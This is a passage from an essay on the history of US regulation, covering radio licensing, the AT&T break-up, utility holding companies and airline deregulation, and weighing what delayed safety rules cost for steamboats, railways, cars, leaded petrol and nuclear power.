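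This theory is hard to disprove because Troesken has no direct measure of corruption from year to year. If the only sign that corruption has become intolerable is that voters replace the system, the theory will fit any history. It also doesn't predict how long a system will last. City price-setting lasted about a decade in many places, while state commissions dominated electricity for about seventy years.

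Commissions could also turn against the companies without being replaced. When fuel and borrowing costs jumped in the 1970s, utilities asked for large rate increases. Customers organised to oppose the increases, and many commissions began to refuse them. Geddes reports that by 1981 the utilities' return on shareholders' money was 3.91 percentage points below the interest rate on new debt.

Geddes regards this as a failure, because it made companies reluctant to build power stations. But it also shows that the commissions had kept their power over prices through the decades when they were friendly to the industry and rarely used that power against it.

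### Radio licences in 1927

In American radio, the government decided who could enter the industry only a few years after it began. Regular broadcasting started in 1920. Under a 1912 law, stations needed a licence from the secretary of commerce, who assigned them wavelengths but could not refuse them. In 1926 the manufacturer Zenith's Chicago station, which was allowed to broadcast only two hours a week, moved to a wavelength reserved for Canada. A federal court ruled that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, couldn't stop it.

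Hoover gave up trying to enforce wavelength assignments that July. About 200 new stations started within months, and many existing ones changed frequency or increased their power, so listeners often heard several stations at once. In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission and let it grant or refuse licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." About a quarter of American households had a radio by then.

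The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that the interference didn't require a licensing system. In November 1926 an Illinois court had protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a competitor that moved too close to its frequency, because the *Tribune* had used it first. More rulings like this might have turned frequencies into private property, which owners could buy, sell and defend in court. Hazlett thinks Congress acted when it did partly to prevent that. Politicians kept their influence over broadcasting, and the large stations got a commission that would keep out competitors.

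The commission's early decisions fit this account. It refused to make room for more stations by widening the range of frequencies for broadcasting, and mostly let the large commercial stations stay on the air. The number of stations fell from more than 700 in 1927 to about 600 in the early 1930s. Many of those that closed belonged to colleges, which often couldn't afford to defend their licences at hearings in Washington.

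Defenders of the act reply that somebody had to prevent interference. More than 700 stations were sharing about 90 channels, and at night a strong signal could disrupt another station hundreds of miles away. The Illinois ruling came from a county court and settled a dispute between two stations. Resolving interference nationwide that way would have taken many lawsuits, and judges in different states might have disagreed, whereas an agency could assign all the channels together.

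In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Moss and Jonathan Lackow questioned whether the refusal to add frequencies was a favour to the large stations. Many radios already in people's homes couldn't have picked up the new channels, so listeners had their own reasons to oppose the change.

Hazlett's case is stronger on who received the licences. The government had to limit the number of stations on each channel to prevent interference, but it could have done so without favouring existing stations or giving them the channels for free. As Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959, it could have auctioned the frequencies instead.

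However, stations didn't own their frequencies, and the act limited broadcasting licences to three years. The government therefore kept considerable leverage over the stations it had protected. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, who had used a popular Kansas station to prescribe medicines to listeners he had never met.

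## Can governments restructure a network decades after people depend on it?

The United States has restructured its telephone, electricity and airline industries, each long after the public had come to rely on it. A regulator can take one radio station off the air without disturbing anyone listening to the others, but changing who owns a national network, or who may compete on it, is much harder because people need the service to continue throughout.

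### The telephone monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the company that became AT&T had a monopoly until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then started, and by 1907 they had about half of US telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines.

In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T offered the government a settlement in a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, as it became known, the company agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines. It kept all of its own telephone business and didn't have to connect its local networks to those of competitors in the same town.

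The federal government then did little to weaken the monopoly for decades. It took over the telephone system in August 1918, during the First World War, and returned the companies in July 1919 without reorganising them. In 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise interstate telephone charges, but it also required companies to get the commission's permission before building new interstate lines. By then AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

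The Justice Department sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military research, objected. In 1956 the government settled for a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries and license its nearly 8,000 existing patents royalty-free.

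*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents owned by others. It finds that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that follow-on inventions rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. A company could sell a hearing aid that used Bell's transistor patents to anyone, but it still had to sell a better telephone exchange to Bell's local companies, which bought mostly from Western Electric.

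Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits the 1956 AT&T decree and open access to the telephone network with helping the internet to grow, and concludes that governments should act early on AI. But the decree came 80 years after Bell's first call, when about three-quarters of American homes had a telephone, so it is better evidence that late intervention can work.

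### How rivals got in

AT&T didn't allow customers to attach anything to its telephones that it hadn't supplied. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The FCC took AT&T's side, but an appeals court overruled the agency in 1956.

The more important case concerned the Carterfone, which the Texan Thomas Carter sold to people working in remote places such as oilfields. The device had a cradle for a telephone handset and passed sound between the handset and a two-way radio. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T couldn't ban equipment that did the network no harm. AT&T responded by making customers rent a protective device from it before they connected other companies' equipment, which discouraged them from buying from competitors. The FCC replaced that requirement with published technical standards, and by late 1977 customers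 could plug in any equipment that met them. The Carterfone ruling therefore took about nine years to have its full effect.

Competition in long-distance service began with microwave radio, which sends calls between towers about 30 miles apart and so needs no continuous wire. In 1959 the FCC let large companies build microwave systems for their own use. In 1963 a small firm called MCI asked to sell microwave lines between Chicago and St Louis to businesses that wanted a permanent link between their offices. The FCC approved the plan in 1969 and opened this specialised market to other firms in 1971.

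MCI needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers' offices, and it complained that Bell obstructed the connections. In the mid-1970s, MCI began selling ordinary long-distance calls, which customers made by dialling into its network through a local number. The FCC told MCI to stop. Appeals court rulings in 1977 and 1978 let MCI continue and made AT&T provide the connections, opening the main long-distance market against the FCC's wishes.

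AT&T had a serious argument against this kind of entry. Regulators had kept long-distance prices high to help pay for cheap local service. Suppose a call cost 20 cents to carry and AT&T charged 50 cents, with the other 30 cents going towards local networks. A competitor that contributed nothing to local service could charge 40 cents and make a good profit, even if it was less efficient than AT&T. Regulators who wanted competition would have to raise local charges or find another way to pay for local networks.

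These early competitors took little of Bell's business. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that in 1974 Bell still had over 85% of local and long-distance service and 82% of the telephone equipment market. The competitors mattered more politically, because MCI's survival depended on fighting AT&T, while a household had little to gain from doing so, for the reasons Stigler gave. MCI and the equipment makers could also give prosecutors detailed evidence of how Bell had kept them out.

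### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued Bell again in November 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect competitors' long-distance services and equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, who was in charge of the case, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration. He believed that regulation itself gave Bell a reason to exclude competitors, because it limited profits from local calls and the company could earn more by using its local networks to protect its other businesses.

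That September the judge refused to dismiss the case, and by the end of the year AT&T's directors had authorised negotiations. In January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local networks, which became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories, its research arm.

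The break-up of AT&T came a little over nine years after the lawsuit and 108 years after the telephone's invention. By then, AT&T had a million employees, and more than nine in ten homes had a telephone. Service continued throughout the break-up. Local charges rose by about 17% in 1984, consistent with AT&T's argument about subsidies, but the share of households with a telephone rose slightly over the rest of the decade. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell to just over half within about ten years.

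Equipment makers benefited quickly. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite research showing that Bell's companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but 58% in 1986. The number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

To estimate the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, or about 1,065 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 31%, so it is much more certain that patents increased than by how much. Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but it produced no fewer important patents, and other companies more than made up the difference.

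Companies can file more patents without inventing more, but that is less likely to explain the increase here because research spending in the industry also jumped after the break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found a 15% rise in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. They still regard a break-up as a last resort because it can be so expensive, but they note that decades of milder remedies had failed to produce the same gains.

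### Breaking up the power companies

State commissions had regulated local electricity companies since the early twentieth century, but they couldn't control the holding companies that came to own shares in those local companies. In 1912 Samuel Insull set up a holding company called Middle West Utilities to buy power companies outside Chicago, and it eventually operated in 32 states. By the early 1930s sixteen holding company groups produced 76% of the electricity from private utilities, and the largest three produced 45%.

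Promoters could control these groups with very little money. Suppose a set of power companies has $800 million in capital, three-quarters of it from bonds and non-voting shares. The voting shares are worth $200 million, so about $100 million buys control. If a holding company raises that $100 million in the same way, $12.5 million is enough to control it. A second holding company on top, financed the same way, reduces the figure to about $1.6 million, or 0.2% of the original capital.

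Holding companies often made money from the local companies by selling them engineering and management services. Profits on these services sometimes ranged from 50% to more than 300% of cost, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a report by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A state commission could set the price of electricity but often couldn't inspect the books of a parent company in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that states couldn't regulate wholesale sales of electricity across state lines.

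Insull protected the industry politically by selling shares to its customers. Cudahy and Henderson's *From Insull to Enron* quotes Insull's publicity chief as saying in 1921 that Illinois had nearly 500,000 utility investors, up from 50,000 two years earlier. Politicians who attacked the utilities risked angering their own voters. But the Depression made this wide ownership a political liability. Holding companies had borrowed so heavily that a modest fall in earnings could leave one unable to pay its interest, and 53 went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936. The collapse of Insull's group in 1932 wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, many of whom then wanted the government to act.

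Congress took less than seven months in 1935 to pass the Public Utility Holding Company Act, but the Federal Trade Commission had already spent seven years investigating the industry. The companies' lobbyists sent Congress almost a million pieces of mail against the bill, copying many of the names from telephone directories. A Senate inquiry exposed the fakes, which helped President Roosevelt get the bill passed.

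The act's most controversial clause, which opponents called the "death sentence", generally limited each holding company to one connected system in a single region. Most holding companies refused to register until 1938, when the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement. The court didn't uphold the break-up clause until 1946. The SEC had largely finished the restructuring by 1952. *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006) gives the number of companies under SEC supervision before and after the restructuring.

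| Companies under SEC supervision | From 1935 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding companies | 214 | 25 |
| Electricity and gas utilities | 922 | 171 |
| Other businesses | 1,054 | 137 |

Most of the 751 utilities became independent of the holding companies and kept supplying the same customers. A holding company could comply by giving its shares in a distant subsidiary to its own shareholders, so investors kept their property and no power stations had to be moved. This made the restructuring much easier than changing the network's equipment would have been.

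The act probably made the utilities financially safer, but it also had drawbacks. Melnyk and Lamb, two energy lawyers who welcomed its repeal, say it discouraged investment by companies that owned other kinds of business. Cudahy and Henderson suggest that larger companies might have handled nuclear power better.

The government had more leverage over the holding companies in 1935 than in 1925, even though about 70% of homes now used electricity. Cudahy and Henderson argue that officials rarely restrain a new industry during a boom, when nobody wants to be blamed for ending the boom. If they are right, a government may have to wait for a crash before it can use powers that would have been better used earlier.

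### The law that let small generators in

The 1935 act broke up the holding companies but left each local utility with its monopoly. A factory that produced spare electricity could usually sell it only to the local utility, which had little reason to offer a good price. An obscure clause in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) changed this by requiring utilities to buy electricity from small renewable plants and from plants that used their leftover heat. Utilities also had to sell these plants back-up power.

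The price could be as high as the utility's avoided cost, meaning what it would otherwise have spent to produce or buy the same electricity. If the next kilowatt-hour would cost the utility 6 cents, it could have to pay a small generator 6 cents for it. A generator that could produce it for 5 cents would make a profit, and the utility's customers would pay no more than before. PURPA also exempted most of these generators from the 1935 act, so a paper mill could sell electricity without the SEC supervising its finances.

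But avoided cost is hard to predict. Some states approved long contracts in the early 1980s because they expected fuel to stay expensive. When fuel prices fell, utilities and their customers had to keep paying far more than the electricity was worth, and by 1995 Congress was considering bills to repeal the requirement.

By 1992 the small generators had shown that a utility didn't need to own every power station on its network. That year Congress exempted a much broader group of independent generators from the 1935 act and let federal regulators order utilities to carry competitors' electricity. Hirsh and Sovacool report that companies other than utilities controlled about a third of generating capacity by 2003, though this included old power stations that utilities had sold.

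By September 2001, 23 states had also passed laws to let customers choose their supplier. Designing a market that worked proved harder than opening an old network to new suppliers. California's new market had already failed, with soaring prices and blackouts in 2000 and 2001. One of its largest utilities went bankrupt, and the state suspended competition. Melnyk and Lamb count six states that had repealed, delayed or suspended such reforms by 2006.

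### Airlines and the rules of 1938

With airlines, the regulation itself had become entrenched. Congress began controlling entry early, in 1938, when American airlines carried little more than a million passengers a year. The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge, and it gave the existing airlines permanent rights to their routes. Over the next forty years passenger traffic grew several hundredfold, but the board admitted no new major airlines. It granted none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to enter the industry.

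Airlines that flew only within one state didn't need the board's permission, so their fares offered a rough comparison. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while one from Boston to Washington, about 60 miles longer, cost $41.67. California's good weather and busy routes explained some of the gap, but economists thought regulation explained much of it.

Senator Edward Kennedy publicised these fares in hearings in 1975, when inflation had made voters angry about prices. Most large airlines and their unions opposed reform because the rules protected profits and wages. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board, and Kahn began allowing discounts and new competition under the existing law. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board lost control over domestic routes in 1981 and over fares in 1983,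 and it closed at the end of 1984.

Airline deregulation was faster than the telephone or electricity reforms, largely because airlines could move planes between routes and nobody had to divide up a network or connect competitors to it. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that fares were 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Much of the harm fell on workers, through lower pay and lost jobs, and Congress had to subsidise flights to small towns.

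### Did the changes last?

The seven regional telephone companies did not stay separate for long. In 1996 Congress let them back into long-distance service on the condition that they first open their local networks to competitors. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took the AT&T name. It bought another regional company the next year. Another group of mergers created Verizon, which bought MCI. By 2011 three companies owned most of what had been the Bell System's telephone business.

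The separation of equipment from phone service lasted much longer. AT&T spun off its manufacturing business in 1996, and neither AT&T nor Verizon makes its own network equipment today. Customers can still attach any telephone that meets the technical standards. Mobile and cable companies also compete with the old local networks, so the mergers did not restore the monopoly of 1974.

Airlines also combined again. Many of the carriers that started after 1978 failed or sold themselves to larger ones, and mergers between 2008 and 2013 left four airlines with about 80% of domestic traffic. The 20 largest private electric utilities raised their share of private generating capacity from 56% in 1992 to 73% in 2000, even before the repeal of the 1935 act took effect in 2006.

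Reconsolidation is weak evidence that governments had lost their leverage, because officials had approved most of these mergers. They could still stop mergers they opposed. AT&T abandoned its purchase of the mobile company T-Mobile USA in 2011 after the Justice Department sued, and a federal court blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines in 2024. But a restructured industry needs continuing supervision, and a later government may not want to provide it.

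### Was the delay a loss of leverage?

These reforms are well known because they were carried out, so they make late restructuring look easier than it usually is. The Justice Department sued the computer company IBM in 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later, on the same day that AT&T agreed to its break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that Bell was the only monopolist the United States had broken up in a century under its main law against monopolies.

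The two lawsuits against Bell allow a better test, because the same government tried to restructure the same company twice. About 60% of homes had a telephone when it sued in 1949, and more than 90% did when it sued again in 1974. The second suit achieved far more, even though the Defense Department objected both times, so leverage did not simply decline as dependence grew. By the 1970s, microwave radio had made competition in long-distance service practical, and MCI and others were eager to compete.

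Control over a mature system can also weaken without a sudden crisis. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, classify American telecommunications as a case of drift rather than crisis. That fits the two decades of small rulings before the break-up, while the holding companies' collapse looks more like a crisis. Hughes's concept of technological momentum allows for both kinds of change, but a government can make small rulings without waiting for a disaster.

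The strongest evidence of lost leverage comes from 1913, when independent companies still ran networks in much of the country and the government could have made AT&T connect with all of them. That would have kept existing competitors in business, which is easier than creating new ones. After AT&T had absorbed many of them, the government needed a nine-year case to reopen the market.

The delay after 1956 also held back innovation. The government gave up its demand for a separate Western Electric that year, and equipment makers waited another 28 years for Bell's local companies to become independent buyers. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that an earlier break-up would have brought more innovation. Their figure of 1,065 extra patents a year can't simply be applied to the 1950s, when there was less to invent in electronics, but an earlier break-up would probably have led to better telephones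 in some of those years.

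## What does delay cost when the problem is safety?

When a technology is dangerous, people die because a safety rule is delayed. The number of people harmed by the delay is roughly the number harmed each year, times the share that the rule would have protected, times the number of years the rule was late. The share is the hardest part to estimate, because accident rates often fall without regulation as engineers improve their designs and operators gain experience.

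Late safety rules have often prevented much of the future harm, but they cannot undo deaths and permanent injuries that have already happened. A government can therefore keep its leverage over a dangerous technology and still allow serious harm by acting late.

### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions on steamboats led to the first American federal safety law, in 1838. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated travel and explosion deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries. Passengers and crew travelled about 50 million miles in 1825 and almost 600 million in 1838. That April, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the law within months.

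The law required boiler inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should check. Inspectors' only pay was the $5 boat owners gave them for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. Many only looked at the boiler, and looking reveals very little about a boiler's strength.

In 1852 Congress set up a federal inspection service for passenger boats. Its inspectors tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split rather than explode, because water barely compresses. The law also required locked safety valves, and licences for engineers and pilots.

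| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before either law | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| 1839–1852, under the weak law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860, under the strong law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The average death rate fell by more than two-thirds between the first two periods, but Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect. Explosions were already becoming rarer before it passed. Builders and crews were making many small improvements, and around 1850 many boats gained a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boilers at the dock, where most explosions happened.

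The 1852 law reduced explosions. Between 1853 and 1860, the explosion rate was about 63% lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The new pumps may explain some of the drop, but Langlois and colleagues found no similar break in the trend in 1848 or 1850, when the pumps were already spreading.

Explosions killed about 1,560 people on these rivers in the 14 years between the two laws. If the stronger law had been in force and had cut deaths by 63%, it would have saved almost 1,000 of them. That may be too optimistic, because some of the best equipment came late. Congress acted early enough in 1838, but it passed a law that was too weak, even though research was available. The government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and by 1836 its researchers had blown up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about the cause.

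Even the stronger law depended on honest local enforcement. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed well over 1,000 people. Congress put inspections under central control in 1871.

### Railway couplers and brakes

In the 1880s most American railway workers still joined freight cars by hand. A man stood between two cars as they came together, guided a metal link into a socket and dropped in a pin. Others walked along the roofs of moving trains to turn the brakes. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one in nine trainmen was injured at work and one in 115 died.

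That year Congress gave railways until January 1898 to fit power brakes and couplers that locked automatically. The Interstate Commerce Commission could extend the deadline, and the railways didn't fully comply until August 1900. The rates below come from McDonald's figures for accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
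| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Most of the fall in deaths came before the first deadline. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, railways had begun fitting the new equipment after 1888, partly because it made them more productive. Deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year after the law passed, too soon for railways to have fitted much new equipment. A depression had cut traffic, so there were fewer cars to couple.

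British railways hardly used automatic couplers, so their record gives some idea of what would have happened in the United States without the couplers. According to Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell by 11% in Britain between 1895 and 1901, and by 35% in the United States. The new equipment therefore probably explains most of the American improvement, but American railways would have installed some of it without being required to.

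The law probably mattered most for the railways that were slow to change. An automatic coupler protects a worker only if the next car has one that fits, and American railways constantly exchanged cars. Coupling accidents injured 3,803 trainmen in 1900, the year of the final deadline, and 2,377 in 1901. Congress achieved this reduction in an industry that already had about a million freight cars, but thousands of men were injured during the extensions.

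### Vehicle safety standards

The United States had 94 million motor vehicles by 1966, when Congress first told the federal government to set safety standards for new ones. The annual figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) add up to 1.54 million traffic deaths by the end of that year.

Driving had become much safer without federal standards. Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 24.1 in 1921 to 4.9 in 1961, or about 4% a year. The rate rose to 5.5 in 1966, then fell to 3.4 in 1975 and 1.2 in 2024, an average decline of about 2.6% a year since 1966. The decline may have slowed because further improvements were harder to find, but the death rate alone is little reason to credit the law.

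In 1975 Sam Peltzman concluded that the first standards hadn't reduced drivers' deaths. He argued that seat belts and other equipment made crashes less deadly, but that drivers who felt safer took more risks and crashed more often. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but still defends the idea that people respond to safety rules by taking more risks. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some riskier driving, but found that the benefits of the equipment were much larger.

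Researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) have since estimated the effect of each device separately. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) calculate that safety equipment saved about 861,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They attribute about 552,000 of these to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, wrongly credits the standards with all 861,000.

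The standards did very little to reduce road deaths at first. If the death rate had stayed at its 1966 level, about 73,000 people would have died on American roads in 1975, but only 45,500 did. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with 1,086 of the 27,500 lives saved. Better roads and the lower speed limit that Congress imposed in 1974 probably account for many of the others.

Car safety standards took years to have their full effect because new cars replaced old ones slowly and most people ignored their seat belts until states began to require their use in 1984. The standards saved about 6,800 lives in their first ten years and almost 28,000 in 2019 alone. A government that delays a standard for new products therefore sees few extra deaths at first, but the products sold during the delay stay in use for years afterwards.

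The standards were cheap for what they achieved. Simons and colleagues estimated that the standards cost $586 billion in 2019 prices, or about $1.1 million per life saved, not counting injuries prevented. These are an agency's estimates of its own success, and they depend on guesses about what manufacturers would have done without the law. But even a much smaller benefit would justify the cost.

### Leaded petrol

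Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. General Motors had found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. This let engineers build more powerful engines. In 1924 the additive poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died.

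The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the public would absorb lead too gradually to notice. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Public Health Service held a public hearing, then appointed a committee of experts.

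The committee had about seven months, in which it examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban if the industry followed safety rules. A study that short couldn't rule out harm from decades of exposure, and the committee had not studied children. It warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not fund it, and sales resumed.

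The industry paid for the research instead. Robert Kehoe, whose threshold for safe exposure later proved wrong, ran an industry-funded laboratory and was medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. He argued that lead was a natural part of the human body because Mexican villagers who lived far from cars had it in their urine, but the villagers' food and pottery contained lead. Few independent scientists studied the question until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

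Medical standards were slow to change. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* notes that in the 1970s American health officials became concerned only when a child's blood lead reached 60 micrograms per decilitre. They now use a reference value of 3.5, and even that isn't safe.

The first effective step against leaded petrol was meant mainly to protect catalytic converters rather than to prevent lead poisoning. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in several other pollutants from new cars. Manufacturers met the target with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. General Motors had sold its stake in the lead additive company in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol for its cars. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they scrapped them,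 and refiners could prevent knocking by processing oil differently. Together these changes undid much of the additive's entrenchment.

The EPA also wanted to cut lead for health reasons. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that officials proposed a rule in February 1972 but struggled to find scientists who would support it in public. The officials argued that the law let them act without irrefutable evidence, and in 1976 an appeals court agreed by five votes to four. Convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduced children's IQ came only in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. The government therefore acted late in the technology's life, but still before this evidence was available.

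The EPA tightened the limit on lead in petrol until 1986, when refiners could add only 0.1 grams per gallon. It estimated that this final cut would cost about $600 million a year, roughly half a cent per gallon of petrol Americans bought. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

Blood lead fell quickly once governments began phasing out leaded petrol. The average American's level dropped by 37% between 1976 and 1980. When Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, 57.8% of its children had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that this share fell to 25.7% within a year and 5.8% by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, but some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

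These policies stopped new exposure but could not repair the damage. Lead builds up in the skeleton, and *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* describes the harm it causes as irreversible and untreatable. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. More than 170 million of them had childhood lead levels above what doctors considered worrying at the time.

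A ban in 1926 would have prevented nearly all of this loss. The estimate comes from a model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it leaves out heart disease, people who had already died and every other country. With an early ban, drivers would have needed less efficient engines or more expensive fuel. The ban would also have required a new law, since the Public Health Service had no clear power to prohibit the additive. Even so, it is hard to imagine drawbacks that would have outweighed half a century of brain damage in children.

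### Britain's red flag laws

Britain regulated self-propelled road vehicles long before most people had seen one. Under a law of 1865, each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which could weigh 12 tons and frightened horses. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk in front. Parliament did not free light vehicles from these rules until 1896, when it let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

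These laws can have held back petrol cars in Britain for ten years at most, because Karl Benz didn't patent his in Germany until 1886. They left little reason to buy a car, and critics often blame them for Britain's late start in making cars. But by 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 vehicles a year, fewer than France but more than Germany, where the car was invented and there was no red flag law. The United States made about 485,000 that year, although its industry had also barely existed before 1896. A large market and mass production evidently mattered much more than a ten-year lead.

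The laws may have done more harm to steam vehicles. Inventors had run steam coaches on British roads in the 1830s, and a speed limit of 4 miles an hour gave later inventors no reason to develop lighter, faster ones. But high road tolls and competition from railways had already driven most steam coaches out of business by the 1840s, and nobody can tell how much better steam vehicles would have become without the laws.

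The safety benefits are just as hard to measure, because Britain has no national figures for road deaths before 1926. With so few vehicles, the laws can't have saved many lives. In August 1896 a car giving demonstration rides in London killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died this way in Britain. In 1926, 4,886 people died on British roads. Parliament had written its strictest rules for a few heavy steam engines and relaxed them just before cars became common.

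### Nuclear power

From 1954, the United States let private companies own nuclear reactors, but only with a federal licence. The Atomic Energy Commission had to approve both the construction and the operation of each plant. It was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split the agency in the mid-1970s.

Commercial reactors never had an unregulated period for comparison, but their safety record is very good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected radiation deaths at zero for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and close to zero for the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan. It attributes about 50 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima. That is probably far too low, since Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, mostly of elderly people, to the disaster's aftermath.

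Chernobyl's reactor lacked the strong containment building that American regulators required, so the accident there gives some idea of what the rules prevented. Three Chernobyls a year would still kill fewer people than American coal plants did in 2010, but the evacuations and contaminated land would be intolerable.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that early choices had locked the world into the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the nuclear reaction. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for submarines because they were compact, and the first large American power plant, which opened in 1957, used a design meant for an aircraft carrier. Subsidies helped spread light-water reactors abroad, and each new plant gave its builders experience that makers of other reactors lacked. Light-water reactors now provide nearly 90% of the world's nuclear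 capacity.

Cowan suggested that another type of reactor might have turned out better than light water with the same investment but, as with the typewriter keyboard, nobody has shown that a better alternative lost. Britain and France started with gas-cooled reactors. France switched to light water in 1969, and Britain's later gas-cooled plants ran years late and far over budget. Canada developed a heavy-water reactor, kept it and made it work, so the lock-in was never complete.

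The original choice of light-water reactors owed much to the Navy and to subsidies. Safety rules didn't cause it, but they reinforced it later because American regulators wrote detailed requirements around those reactors. A company with a different design has to work out with the regulator which requirements should apply. In 2023 the United States approved construction of a reactor that isn't cooled by water, the first such approval in more than 50 years.

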